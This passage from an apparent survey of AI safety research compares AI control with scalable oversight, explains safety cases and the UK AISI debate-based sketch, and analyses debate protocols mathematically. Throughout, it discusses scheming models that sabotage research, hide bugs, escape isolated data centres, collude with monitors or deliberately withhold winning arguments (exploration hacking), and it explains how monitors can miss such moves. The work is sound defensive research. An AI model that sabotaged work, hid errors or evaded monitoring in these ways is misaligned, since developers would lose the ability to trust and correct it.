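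Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an early scheming model causes a catastrophe and, if it doesn't, a 60% chance that a later model does. The total risk is

1 − (0.95 × 0.40) = 62%.

Perfect control of the early model would reduce this only to 60%. But if control also led to research that cut the later risk from 60% to 40%, the total would fall to 40%. Nearly all the benefit in this example comes from the research, so the case for control depends heavily on the quality of that research.

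Buck Shlegeris of Redwood replied that this was a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but a very unconvincing argument for giving it less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. He considers it robustly good to stop early models from escaping or massively sabotaging research. He also counts getting useful research out of scheming models as part of control, but considers getting good research out of models that aren't scheming a separate problem. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found their main disagreement but hadn't debated it. Unlike Shlegeris, he expects scheming in early models to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems.

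Wentworth's objection is strong against control as a complete plan, but Shlegeris says control isn't one. The objection is also a good argument for scalable oversight, since a better judge should catch research that is attractive but wrong. This would probably not reassure Wentworth much, because in one of his scenarios the researchers ask the model to criticise its own proposal and get arguments that sound good to them but have fatal gaps.

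### Two questions and two kinds of argument

The UK AI Security Institute organises its research funding around two questions, set out in *Our priority research areas*. The first is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if the systems may attempt them. The second is how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million, supports work on both.

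Control is meant to stop harmful actions. Scalable oversight is mainly meant to help developers build models that don't attempt them, but it isn't enough on its own. Even if it let developers reward exactly the right behaviour, they would still need to know that the model had learned what they intended and would keep behaving that way after training.

| | Scalable oversight | AI control |
|---|---|---|
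| What is claimed | The overseer can judge the work accurately enough to train good behaviour and recognise bad behaviour | The model can't cause a catastrophe, even if it tries |
| What is assumed about motives | Nothing fixed; training on accurate judgements should help to make them good | The model may be trying to cause harm |
| When most of the work happens | In training | In deployment, including use inside the company |
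| Which behaviour counts | Mostly average behaviour | Worst-case behaviour |
| What breaks the argument | Errors that the overseer can't detect, or a model that behaves differently after training | A model too capable for the safeguards, colluding monitors, a harm missing from the list, or an alert that nobody acts on |

The difference between average and worst-case behaviour can be very large. A typical guarantee in theoretical work on training is that the model behaves correctly in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, where ε is a small error rate. UK AISI explains that the standard theory treats the remaining errors as randomly distributed, but in the worst case for safety, the model can choose where they occur.

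Suppose the error rate ε is 0.1% and an agent makes 10,000 code changes, 100 of which affect critical systems. About ten of the changes will be bad. If they fall at random, there is roughly a 10% chance that any of them affects a critical system. If the agent chooses which changes to make bad, all ten can affect critical systems. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a company that knew only that rate could not tell which case it was in.

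### Testing an oversight method twice

Ansh, who wanted researchers to combine scalable oversight with weak-to-strong methods, also proposed judging both under two separate assumptions. One is that even the most capable models are not scheming. The other is that they are scheming, and are working against the oversight method in whatever way would damage it most.

If there is no scheming, researchers can use *sandwiching*, in which non-experts, or a weaker model in their place, supervise a model on tasks that experts can grade afterwards. The researchers hide the correct answers, get the best results they can, and then check how good those results are. Ansh suggests looking for subjects that resemble AI safety research but are easier to grade, and gives designing secure cryptography as a possible example.

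Good results on such tasks don't rule out scheming. A model may be able to tell the cryptography test from the safety research the company cares about, and do honest work only on the test. So Ansh, following Redwood's work on control, wants separate results that assume the model is scheming.

The two results can favour different methods. Suppose method A lets reviewers judge 90% of code changes correctly if the agent isn't scheming, but only 55% if it is, while with method B the figures are 82% and 78%. If the chance of scheming is 10%, A has the higher expected accuracy, at 86.5% against 81.6%. B is more accurate once the chance of scheming rises above about 26%. For a low-stakes task, such as drafting reports that colleagues will check, A might be the sensible choice. If the agent has access to the password system, B could be better even if scheming is quite unlikely, because one successful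 attack could outweigh thousands of correct judgements.

Ansh warns that the scheming assumption may be unfair to some weak-to-strong methods. Some of them examine a model's internal workings, so a meaningful adversarial test would have to let testers alter those workings, probably in ways that a real scheming model couldn't. The conservative approach to control also assumes that researchers won't learn much about how training shapes a model, which is what weak-to-strong research tries to find out. A method could therefore fail the test and still be useful. One commenter on the post expects some scalable oversight methods to do well even under this harsh standard, and considers them the more reliable answer to models that deliberately subvert their overseers.

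UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* has since called for tests covering a similar pair of conditions: behaviour that people can't efficiently oversee, and models that might actively try to deceive them.

### Where a better reviewer serves both

Control often ends with a person or a model deciding whether a suspicious action is harmful. Redwood calls this a scalable oversight problem and lists better use of expensive human review among the main kinds of control technique. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's approach, a cheap monitor checks everything and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable and expensive one, which could use methods such as debate.

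Suppose the cheap monitor flags 80% of harmful code changes, and the reviewer recognises half of the harmful changes that reach them. The company then stops 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of all harmful changes. If a critic that points out suspicious lines raises the reviewer's success rate to 90%, the company stops 72%. The critic would also make the reviewer's judgements more useful for training. But even a perfect reviewer could stop only 80% of the harmful changes, because the monitor doesn't flag the other 20%.

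Careful review is therefore not enough for control, and better review isn't always necessary. If a company can't judge an agent's work in some area, it can give that work to a weaker model it trusts, or not use AI there at all. Scalable oversight is more useful when the company isn't willing to give up the stronger model's help.

Scalable oversight and control overlap because one oversight process can both train a model and monitor it, as a discussion under *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* points out. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that developers may want to avoid training a model on its monitor's verdicts, because the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. A company can apply what it learns about good reviewing to both training and monitoring, but it may need to keep some of its reviewers' verdicts out of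 training so that they remain a reliable check.

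## How a safety case combines the two

A company that uses both approaches still has to decide whether its agent is safe enough to deploy. It may know how often its reviewers judge code correctly, how its monitors performed in adversarial tests, and why its training method should reward honest reports. A *safety case* combines these findings into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

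Safety cases come from engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them. Regulators who use safety cases set a goal and leave each operator to argue that its own system meets it, instead of prescribing the same rules for everyone. This flexibility is attractive for AI because nobody yet knows what the right rules are.

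*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI catastrophes. The developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of deployment is below some threshold, for example 0.1%, with lower thresholds for worse outcomes. The argument depends on the setting, so a case for an agent that drafts reports on an isolated computer doesn't cover the same agent once it has access to the company's passwords.

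### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with one claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Engineers usually draw the result as a diagram. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use a notation with four main parts:

- A *claim* is a statement about the system or its setting that the developer has to defend.
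- An *argument* explains why some evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a claim.
- *Evidence* is information that supports a claim directly, such as a test result, a proof or a survey of experts.
- A *defeater* is a possible fact that would make the evidence wrong or insufficient. The developer has to explain how it has dealt with each defeater, or why the defeater isn't a concern.

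Suppose a company claims that its agent can't copy the model's weights to an outside server. It might argue that data can leave the building only over the network or on a storage device, and that the agent can use neither. The evidence might be a test of the network and a record of everyone who enters the server room. One defeater would be that an engineer might connect a laptop to install an update.

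The argument also needs a supporting claim, called a *side-claim* in the notation, that there is no other route. This could easily be the weakest part of the case, because evidence about two routes can't show that a third doesn't exist.

A company can also replace a claim in its argument with one that is easier to test. If it can't check whether its reviewers judge research reports correctly, it might show that they judge mathematical proofs correctly. It then has to explain why success with proofs is a good guide to success with reports.

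### Three kinds of argument

A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a given harm, that its surroundings would prevent the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it. Clymer and colleagues call these *inability*, *control* and *trustworthiness* arguments.

An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, including one with no monitoring and plenty of computing power. Testers list the ways the model, or someone using it, could cause the harm. They then devise tasks the model would have to complete to carry out those plans, and show that it fails them even after being trained on them. For example, an agent that can't find its way around an unfamiliar computer network, even with practice, probably can't steal its own weights. The developer must also show that the testers thought of enough plans, which is difficult because users may later connect the model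 to software that makes it more capable.

A control argument has the same form but leaves the safeguards in place. For example, an agent might be able to steal its weights from an ordinary office computer but not from one with no outside connection.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the model could cause the harm but argues that it will behave as intended in deployment. The evidence is that the model did so wherever people could judge its behaviour reliably. Scalable oversight helps people judge behaviour, but it helps less with predicting it, because a rare input that no test included may cause a failure, and the model may be scheming.

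Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability arguments, then on control, and then on trustworthiness as models improve. For still more capable systems they add *deference*, in which developers accept AI advisers' judgement that another system is safe. Developers would first need a trustworthiness argument for the advisers.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes inability arguments as relatively well established, and reports that no well-established methods yet support the other kinds of argument. This is a problem because developers lose the inability argument as their models become more capable. By mid-2026, some developers could no longer rule out that their models would give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

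A safety case can use different arguments for different harms. For example, a company might argue that an agent is unable to design a weapon, that it can't get past the safeguards around its weights, and that it can be trusted to report its results honestly. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues instead combines trustworthiness and control in a single argument about one harm.

### A researcher in an isolated data centre

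A safety case sketch sets out an argument that a developer could make if future research supplied the missing evidence. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe theirs as the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument, which they call an alignment argument. They say it is also the first to rest mainly on theory about training instead of tests of the finished model.

In the sketch, a company uses a model to do AI research, including alignment research. The model is somewhat better than people at this work. The company deploys it in two forms.

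One copy is a research agent in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, such as what rule another agent should use to decide which information to keep readily available. For a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, it can use the data centre's computers freely, doing work that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre.

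The other copy advises staff on research plans. It can't run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. The company asks both copies only about AI research and leaves out questions that depend on value judgements, because it expects people to have fewer shared biases about technical matters.

The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research. It might invent data, design a misleading experiment or hide a bug in its code, and the company might then rely on the false result when it builds its next model.

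The two copies need separate arguments. The agent can affect the outside world only through what it sends out, unless it escapes. The adviser talks to staff and could manipulate or blackmail them, or give bad advice to people who have come to depend on it. The company must also show that the two copies can't coordinate in secret. The sketch details only the argument for the agent, so even completing it would not show that the whole deployment was safe.

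### Four claims about the agent

To show that the agent won't cause an unacceptable outcome, the developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached the intended equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction, ε′, of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate doesn't rise above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

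The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers. An innocent mistake therefore counts towards the error rate just as a lie does.

**Reaching the equilibrium.** Two debaters are at an *equilibrium* when neither could do better by changing how it argues. Training should move them towards one, because it rewards each debater for winning. But training changes a model in small steps, so it can stop at a *local* equilibrium, where no small change helps. Suppose Bob, who attacks the agent's reports, wins 30% of his debates and can't improve on that with small changes to his arguments, but would win 50% with a completely different line of attack. The reports would then look better than they are. The sketch therefore requires an approximately *global* equilibrium, where no available strategy would do much better.

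A developer can tell that training has levelled off when more of it stops improving the results, but showing that it has levelled off in the right place is much harder. Buhl and colleagues note that computers can quickly find equilibria in a much simpler type of game, but they consider this weak evidence about debate. They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids certain winning arguments so that training can't reinforce them. They want a guarantee that this isn't happening, but don't yet know how to get one.

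**Rewarding correct answers.** The company needs debate because nobody can mark the agent's answers, so it can't test the second claim by marking them either. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, that would generate every possible argument and counterargument and have a judge decide every end point. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, M would examine all 729 end points, whereas a debate reaches one. The developer has to show that debate gives almost the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

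A mathematical proof would have to establish the link between debate and M. The link fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument. The sketch relies on a new set of debate rules, called *prover-estimator debate*, that may prevent this.

The truth of M's answers depends on what people can settle by argument. An experienced researcher may know that a project is unpromising without being able to defend this step by step, so M could miss some truths. It could also accept falsehoods. Suppose Alice argues that a training method makes models honest. In one branch of the debate, "honest" means admitting uncertainty, and in another it means never stating a falsehood. If each judge sees only one end point, the judges might approve every end point even though the argument as a whole is invalid. Some debate rules penalize this inconsistency, but the rules of prover-estimator debate don't.

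M's answers also depend on the human judges, whose shared biases again matter more than their random mistakes. A developer could hold trial debates about mathematics and count how often the judges reach the wrong verdict. But people may be worse at judging research than mathematics, and nobody knows how many shared errors would be acceptable.

In practice, a model that simulates the human judges would decide the debates. The developer must therefore show that this model represents human judgement faithfully and isn't scheming, alone or with the debaters. In 2026, developers increasingly use AI models as overseers, and the alignment of those models also remains unverified.

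Finally, because debate only approximates M, the answers must be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities that go into M don't change its output. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to support this yet and leave the space for evidence blank. Under prover-estimator debate, an unstable question should produce no answer instead of a wrong one, so instability would make the agent less useful but not less safe.

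The third claim is that the agent's error rate stays low after training, when it will meet questions unlike those it has practised on. The developer therefore keeps training the agent online, using debate to evaluate every answer and action and regularly retraining it with the same rewards as before. Much of the evidence for this claim would be practical, such as evidence that retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy of the agent.

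Some errors will remain, and a scheming agent could make them where the judges can't see them. Buhl and colleagues have no good way to tell where the judges fail or how much damage would follow, so they treat every remaining error as the worst action the agent could have taken and ask whether the setting would still be safe.

The sketch identifies three ways the agent could do serious harm: by sending out a false paper, sending out malicious software, or escaping from the data centre. It pursues only the first. It argues that sabotage would take a certain number of bad actions to succeed, and that an agent with an error rate of ε is very unlikely to take that many before the company resets the data centre.

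A final check makes sabotage harder. The developer trains a version of the model to look for untrue claims in the paper, holds several debates about it, and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate, and the debates were independent, it would pass five debates only about 0.03% of the time. But if the judges can't recognise the flaw, the debates aren't independent. The paper can pass every one, and repeating the debate adds almost no protection.

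The check could also miss a paper in which every sentence is true but the overall impression is false. Judging each of the agent's actions while it prepares the paper may catch some of these cases, though Buhl and colleagues think other methods might be necessary for errors that look innocent individually.

### Where control enters the argument

The claims about reaching the equilibrium and rewarding correct answers depend on scalable oversight, and the claim about deployment extends that oversight beyond the original training. The claim about remaining errors depends on control reasoning, because it involves assuming that the agent is hostile and working out what the setting would allow it to do. Buhl and colleagues say this gives their argument a "control" flavour.

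They call it debatable whether the safety case as a whole is an example of control, alignment or both. The case allows for some of the agent's outputs being misaligned, which resembles control, but it relies mainly on changes to training, which is more typical of alignment.

A control argument normally allows for a hostile agent that might misbehave at any moment. In the sketch, the agent can misbehave in at most a fraction ε of its actions, because the other claims have established that limit.

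Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives a general form for a control safety case. The developer claims that if the model produced a harmful output, someone would notice and act in time to prevent the harm. The developer can defend this claim without knowing what goals the model learned in training, but it has to define the outcomes it wants to avoid and show that the safeguards cover all of the model's outputs. It must also justify which models it trusts to do the checking and report how the safeguards performed in adversarial tests.

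Scalable oversight can help with checking as well as training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats the two uses separately, because their results support different safety cases even where the methods are similar.

One mistake can damage some safety arguments more than others. Suppose a developer is 90% confident in the first of the debate-based sketch's four claims, and 90% confident in each later claim provided that the earlier ones are true. Its confidence in the whole argument should be about 66% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The control reasoning at the end can't make up for a mistake in the earlier claims, because it takes the error rate ε as given. If exploration hacking has made the true error rate ten times higher than ε, the developer has shown only that the setting could tolerate an agent that makes errors a tenth as often as the real one.

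A separate control case would be a more useful backup. If it had an 80% chance of being sound, independently of the debate-based argument, the chance that both were unsound would be about 7% (0.34 × 0.2). Buhl and colleagues suggest that several independent arguments might make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. The two arguments probably wouldn't be fully independent, though, because both might rely on the same data centre, or on the same experts to list the ways an agent could cause harm.

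### Giving the gaps to specialists

Each gap in the sketch is a *subproblem*, a separate question that someone must answer for one of the claims to hold. The table lists the main subproblems from the sketch and from the research agenda that UK AISI published with it in May 2025.

| Subproblem | Claim it supports | Field that could solve it | Status in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can realistic training find the right equilibrium in a reasonable time? | Training reached the equilibrium | Learning theory and game theory | Weak evidence from simpler games |
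| Are the debaters holding back winning arguments? | Training reached the equilibrium | Learning theory and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | Early ideas, but no reliable method |
| Can the rules of debate stop obfuscated arguments from winning? | The equilibrium rewards correct answers | Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require | New rules proposed, with the proof still unpublished |
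| Do answers stay the same when the underlying probabilities change slightly? | The equilibrium rewards correct answers | Complexity theory, with experiments on people and models | No evidence offered |
| How often do human judges make the same mistake? | The equilibrium rewards correct answers | Cognitive science | Trial debates proposed |
| Can continued training keep the error rate down? | The error rate stays bounded | Machine learning | A straightforward argument for low stakes, but unsolved for high stakes |
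| Can an agent do harm through many choices that each look acceptable? | The setting tolerates the remaining errors | Game theory and reinforcement learning | No agreed formal definition of the problem |
| How many bad actions would successful sabotage take? | The setting tolerates the remaining errors | Security analysis | Hypothetical evidence only |

UK AISI divides the work this way so that specialists can make progress on different parts at the same time. It argues in its agenda that alignment researchers struggle to see which problems are most urgent, because the value of one result depends on what everyone else is doing. They tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that are just as important overall. With a safety case, researchers can see where each result would fit.

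A complexity theorist can then work on the rules of debate without knowing how to train a language model, and the Institute can fund experts who have never worked on AI safety. The Institute estimated that there were enough existing problems for ten times as many theorists as were working on alignment at the time.

One subproblem is to find inputs that would make a model behave badly even though it behaves well on ordinary ones. This gives interpretability researchers a narrower target than explaining everything inside the model. Debate researchers can work on their own part, assuming that somebody will solve this one.

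In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) expects many of the subproblems to remain important even if another method of scalable oversight replaces debate. For example, a developer would still need to show that training had converged on the intended behaviour. Pfau sees the approach as a compromise between testing alone, which can't cover every case in advance, and a complete proof that the model always behaves safely, which seems too hard.

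One commenter on the agenda didn't expect debate to succeed. They agreed that the subproblems would be useful anyway, but doubted that all of them could be made small enough. Almost any human error looks systematic when human thinking is described in enough detail, so the subproblem about judges could become as large as the alignment problem.

A reply proposed assuming only that judges get a small, unknown fraction of their questions wrong. Debate rules could then require testing whether errors in the worst possible places would reverse the answer, and reporting uncertainty if they would.

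Suppose the judges are wrong about seven of the 729 end points in Alice and Bob's debate. If the judges would favour Alice at every end point, seven errors couldn't reverse the result, because that would take at least 27, one for each way Alice could respond to a fixed plan of Bob's. But if Bob has a plan that already wins in 26 of those 27 cases, a single error could decide the debate, and the rules should give no answer. The developer still has to find out how often judges are wrong, but this is a much smaller task than describing every human bias.

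Feakins and colleagues are more sceptical of splitting up safety cases. They criticise a proposal for a separate case for the earliest stage of training, because decisions at each stage affect the others. In the debate-based sketch, for example, prover-estimator debate is meant to solve obfuscated arguments, but it adds a need for stable answers and doesn't protect against words that change their meaning. Specialists can still work separately, as long as someone checks that their solutions fit together.

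### How much the sketch establishes

Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases concentrate on whether a finished model passes its tests. The safety case for an aircraft engine includes test results, but it also covers the decisions that made the engine safe. The debate-based sketch is less open to this criticism than most, because its main evidence concerns training. Still, it starts with a model already trained on a large body of text, and it doesn't examine the company's earlier decisions in detail.

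Even a detailed safety case can become paperwork that justifies a decision the company has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who introduced AI control, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence, according to Feakins and colleagues. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development.

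Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers also read a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous. This seems sensible when the developer writes the safety case and wants approval. Feakins and colleagues point out that British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Even so, reviewers might learn something from reading both.

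A company could also neglect useful precautions because they add little to its safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of training a model without rewarding it for plans that unfold over many steps. This can remove a reason for the model to deceive its overseer. But it helps most when the overseer wouldn't notice the deception, so its benefit is hard to demonstrate.

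Buhl and colleagues concede that their argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better ones before they can rely on alignment arguments at all. They call the lack of a guarantee against exploration hacking a major gap, and expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Most earlier experiments on debate used simple formats and a single reading-comprehension dataset, so there was little evidence about research tasks. It is also unclear how far a habit of answering correctly would carry over to acting well while doing alignment research.

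The argument applies only where the stakes are low, because in high-stakes settings it would be too late to retrain the agent after a bad action. Buhl and colleagues think the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings. They hope that an earlier model, under careful restrictions, could do the alignment research needed to make those later systems safe.

Redwood hopes to use controlled models for the same purpose. If completed, the debate-based case would partly answer John Wentworth's objection to that plan, because it would limit the agent's honest mistakes as well as its lies.

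## Whether an honest argument can beat an obscure one

The debate-based safety case depends on the game rewarding correct answers. To study whether it does, theorists replace the human judge with a computer program that has limited time, and ask which questions the debate would then settle correctly.

### What perfect debaters could settle

Complexity theory groups yes-or-no questions by how much computing they need. The class P contains those that a computer can answer in *polynomial time*, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with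 a limited number of turns.

Irving and colleagues match these classes to ways of supervising a model. A judge working alone in polynomial time can settle questions in P. If a model supplies an answer and the judge checks it, they can settle questions in NP. If two debaters play perfectly and the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

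Suppose the question is how many primes there are below a million. The answer is 78,498, but Alice says 78,500. Under the rules, she must also say how many of these are below 500,000, which fixes her figure for the upper half. Since her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks a half where it is. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about twenty splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge never has to count the primes, and if Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob could not have won.

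Barnes and Christiano later added *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. This makes it harder for the opponent to change the meaning of a word to suit each objection, because the copy may define the word differently. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, the class of questions where a proof of "yes" may be exponentially long. For a question 100 characters long, such a proof could have 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than anyone could store.

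These results are weak evidence about real models because they assume debaters with unlimited computing power. To say which half of Alice's count is wrong, Bob has to count the primes himself. He can do this up to a million, but not up to a number with several hundred digits. Irving and colleagues call their results "analogies only". The results show that a judge's limited time doesn't by itself rule out good supervision, but not that a real model in Bob's place could find the winning reply.

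### An argument with one false step

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported experiments in which people debated under rules like these in front of human judges. Changing the rules fixed several problems, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for these *obfuscated arguments* and thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

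Suppose Alice argues in 100 steps that a code change can't leak passwords. Every step looks sound, but step 63 is false. Bob is nearly certain from long experience with similar code that the conclusion is wrong, but he can't prove it or find the bad step. The judge has time to examine one step. If Bob picks at random, he has a 1% chance of choosing step 63. Otherwise, the judge sees Alice defend a true step and decides in her favour.

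If the judge ignores Bob's complaint that there must be a mistake somewhere, false arguments win. But a correct 100-step argument would look the same to the judge as a flawed one, so if the judge accepts the complaint, Bob could use it to defeat every long argument, including the honest ones.

Alice can make a false argument without knowing where her mistake is, and an equally capable Bob may be unable to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that uses prime numbers. A quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing any of its factors. Alice claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims is false. For 8,051, which is 83 × 97, Bob could find a false claim by hand. For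 a 600-digit number made by multiplying two large random primes, nobody knows a feasible way to do this, and widely used encryption depends on that difficulty. Alice doesn't know which of her claims is false either.

Bob could win here by showing the judge the quick test, if the rules allowed it. But the example shows that two equally capable debaters can both know an argument is wrong without either being able to find the error. Lying is then easier than refuting the lie, the reverse of what Irving and colleagues hoped. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also see the human debates as a serious warning about training, because obfuscation arose in them without anyone planning it.

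### Writing out every step

*Doubly-efficient debate*, from 2023, keeps Alice from hiding an error by making her write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob wins if it is wrong; otherwise Alice wins. In the example, Bob can now find the false step among the 100 because each is small enough for him to check.

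The theorem covers any question that someone could answer by following T steps, some of which may require human judgement. The honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, only slightly more than following the steps once. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power, which makes this a much better result for real models than the one about PSPACE.

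*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also describes a version of debate for questions on which people disagree. In its example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would agree that it has a clear flaw. If Bob challenges her prediction, the judge asks a group of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to what she predicted.

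This version also assumes that changing the probabilities of the human judgements by one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even when K is 1, the published rules would still need about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. The formula behind that number was designed for a proof, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer.

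The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that Alice can write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when a version that only a model can judge is short. For a 3,000-line code change, Alice might have to document why every part works and answer every plausible objection in advance. Splitting up the argument during the debate would avoid this but bring back the obfuscation problem.

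### Betting on the mistake

*Prover-estimator debate* lets Alice, the prover, split up her argument as she goes, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the mistake. He only estimates how likely each claim is to be true.

The debate begins with Alice's answer and Bob's estimate of the probability that the claim is true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice bets that Bob's latest probability for the current claim is too high or too low, or declines to bet.
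2. Alice splits the current claim into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims for the next round.

Alice gains whatever Bob loses, and the amount depends on how far Bob's earlier probability was from the one his new probabilities imply. Suppose Bob said that a claim was 90% likely, and Alice bets that this is too high. If his probabilities for its parts then imply 60%, she can expect to gain 0.3 times the stake. If they imply 95%, she can expect to lose 0.05 times the stake. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. The stakes rise each round, so Bob can't profit overall by misleading people early and becoming honest later.

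For simplicity, suppose Alice presents all 100 steps of her argument about passwords at once, and Bob says that each is 99% likely to be true but that exactly one is false. If Alice bets that 99% is too low for a particular step, she gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. Over 100 debates with the mistake in a random place, she can expect 99 gains and one loss, which add up to zero. She could win a lot by betting against the false step, but only if she knew which it was, and the bet would show the judge her own mistake.

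Alice also gets a small reward at the start, based on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate. If she can't gain reward from Bob's later estimates, this is all she can get, and the most reliable way to get it is to answer correctly.

The theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues has two parts. First, if Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly, and her way of splitting the question is stable, she can guarantee herself a certain positive reward on average, whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who can keep her average reward close to what her share of correct answers would earn. Bob can do this without knowing the truth, as long as Alice can't tell, on average, how his probabilities differ from it.

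When Alice chooses her strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can, she does best by answering almost every question correctly. But this result depends on strict conditions. If the debate has five rounds of splitting and the stakes quadruple each round, guaranteeing that Alice is right at least 95% of the time requires each assumption to hold on all but about one question in 400,000.

The proof also leaves two practical problems. First, Bob's computing needs grow extremely fast with the number of smaller claims Alice splits each claim into. The formula includes a factor of 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten. Second, the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but constructing him by its method would require the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces him.

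The first published version of the proof contained an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and joined as co-authors on a revised version dated July 2026.

### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

Under the corrected definition of stability, a number ρ (rho) limits how much small doubts about the parts of an argument can affect its conclusion. If each part's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion can change with probability at most ρ × ε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

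Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. Reversing the conclusion would require overturning 17 of those 66, about a quarter, so ρ is about 4. But the 100-step argument fails if any step is false. If one step is picked at random and made false, each step has only a 1% chance of being the one picked, but the argument always fails, so ρ is 100.

If Alice can find only unstable arguments, she loses on average even when she is right. Bob can spread small doubts over many steps, and she can't show that any one doubt is unreasonable. The company then gets no answer it can accept. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can still defeat false arguments on average, stable or not.

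Sometimes Alice can replace an unstable argument with a stable one. She might defend her code with many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single test. But a claim that 3,000 lines contain no security hole is hard to defend this way, because one hole makes it false. So debate may not answer some of the questions a company most wants settled. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for proofs that a computer can check, and using debate for the rest.

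They left open whether better rules could remove the need for stability. In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues) showed that they can't in general if debate can use human judgement only by asking people questions. The paper also gave simpler rules for stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true, and Bob calculates ρ for the result. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob uses the argument's structure to calculate the probability of picking each part, then picks one at random for the next round.

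Suppose Alice falsely says that 66 of the 99 papers support her claim, when at most 49 do. At least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so if Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one that doesn't. If she says that 50 papers support her, a single mistake could reverse the result, and she loses for making such a delicate argument.

With three levels of splitting and ρ = 4 at each, one debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a dishonest Alice. Running 293 debates would catch her at least once with 99% probability, while checking every end point would mean examining 99³ = 970,299. Bob would not have this advantage if ρ were 99 at each level.

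Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. This is a stronger guarantee than that of prover-estimator debate, which holds only on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had thought an average guarantee was the most anyone could prove. Li and colleagues also expect the new rules to make training more stable, because Bob's best strategy no longer depends on Alice's.

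But they prove that no rules can do much better on the same argument. With d levels of splitting, reliably finding a false claim takes at least on the order of ρᵈ human judgements. Researchers could get around this limit only by learning something about how people reach their judgements, instead of using only the judgements themselves. Alice can also look for a more stable argument, but if none exists, changing the debate format won't help.

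### One model instead of two

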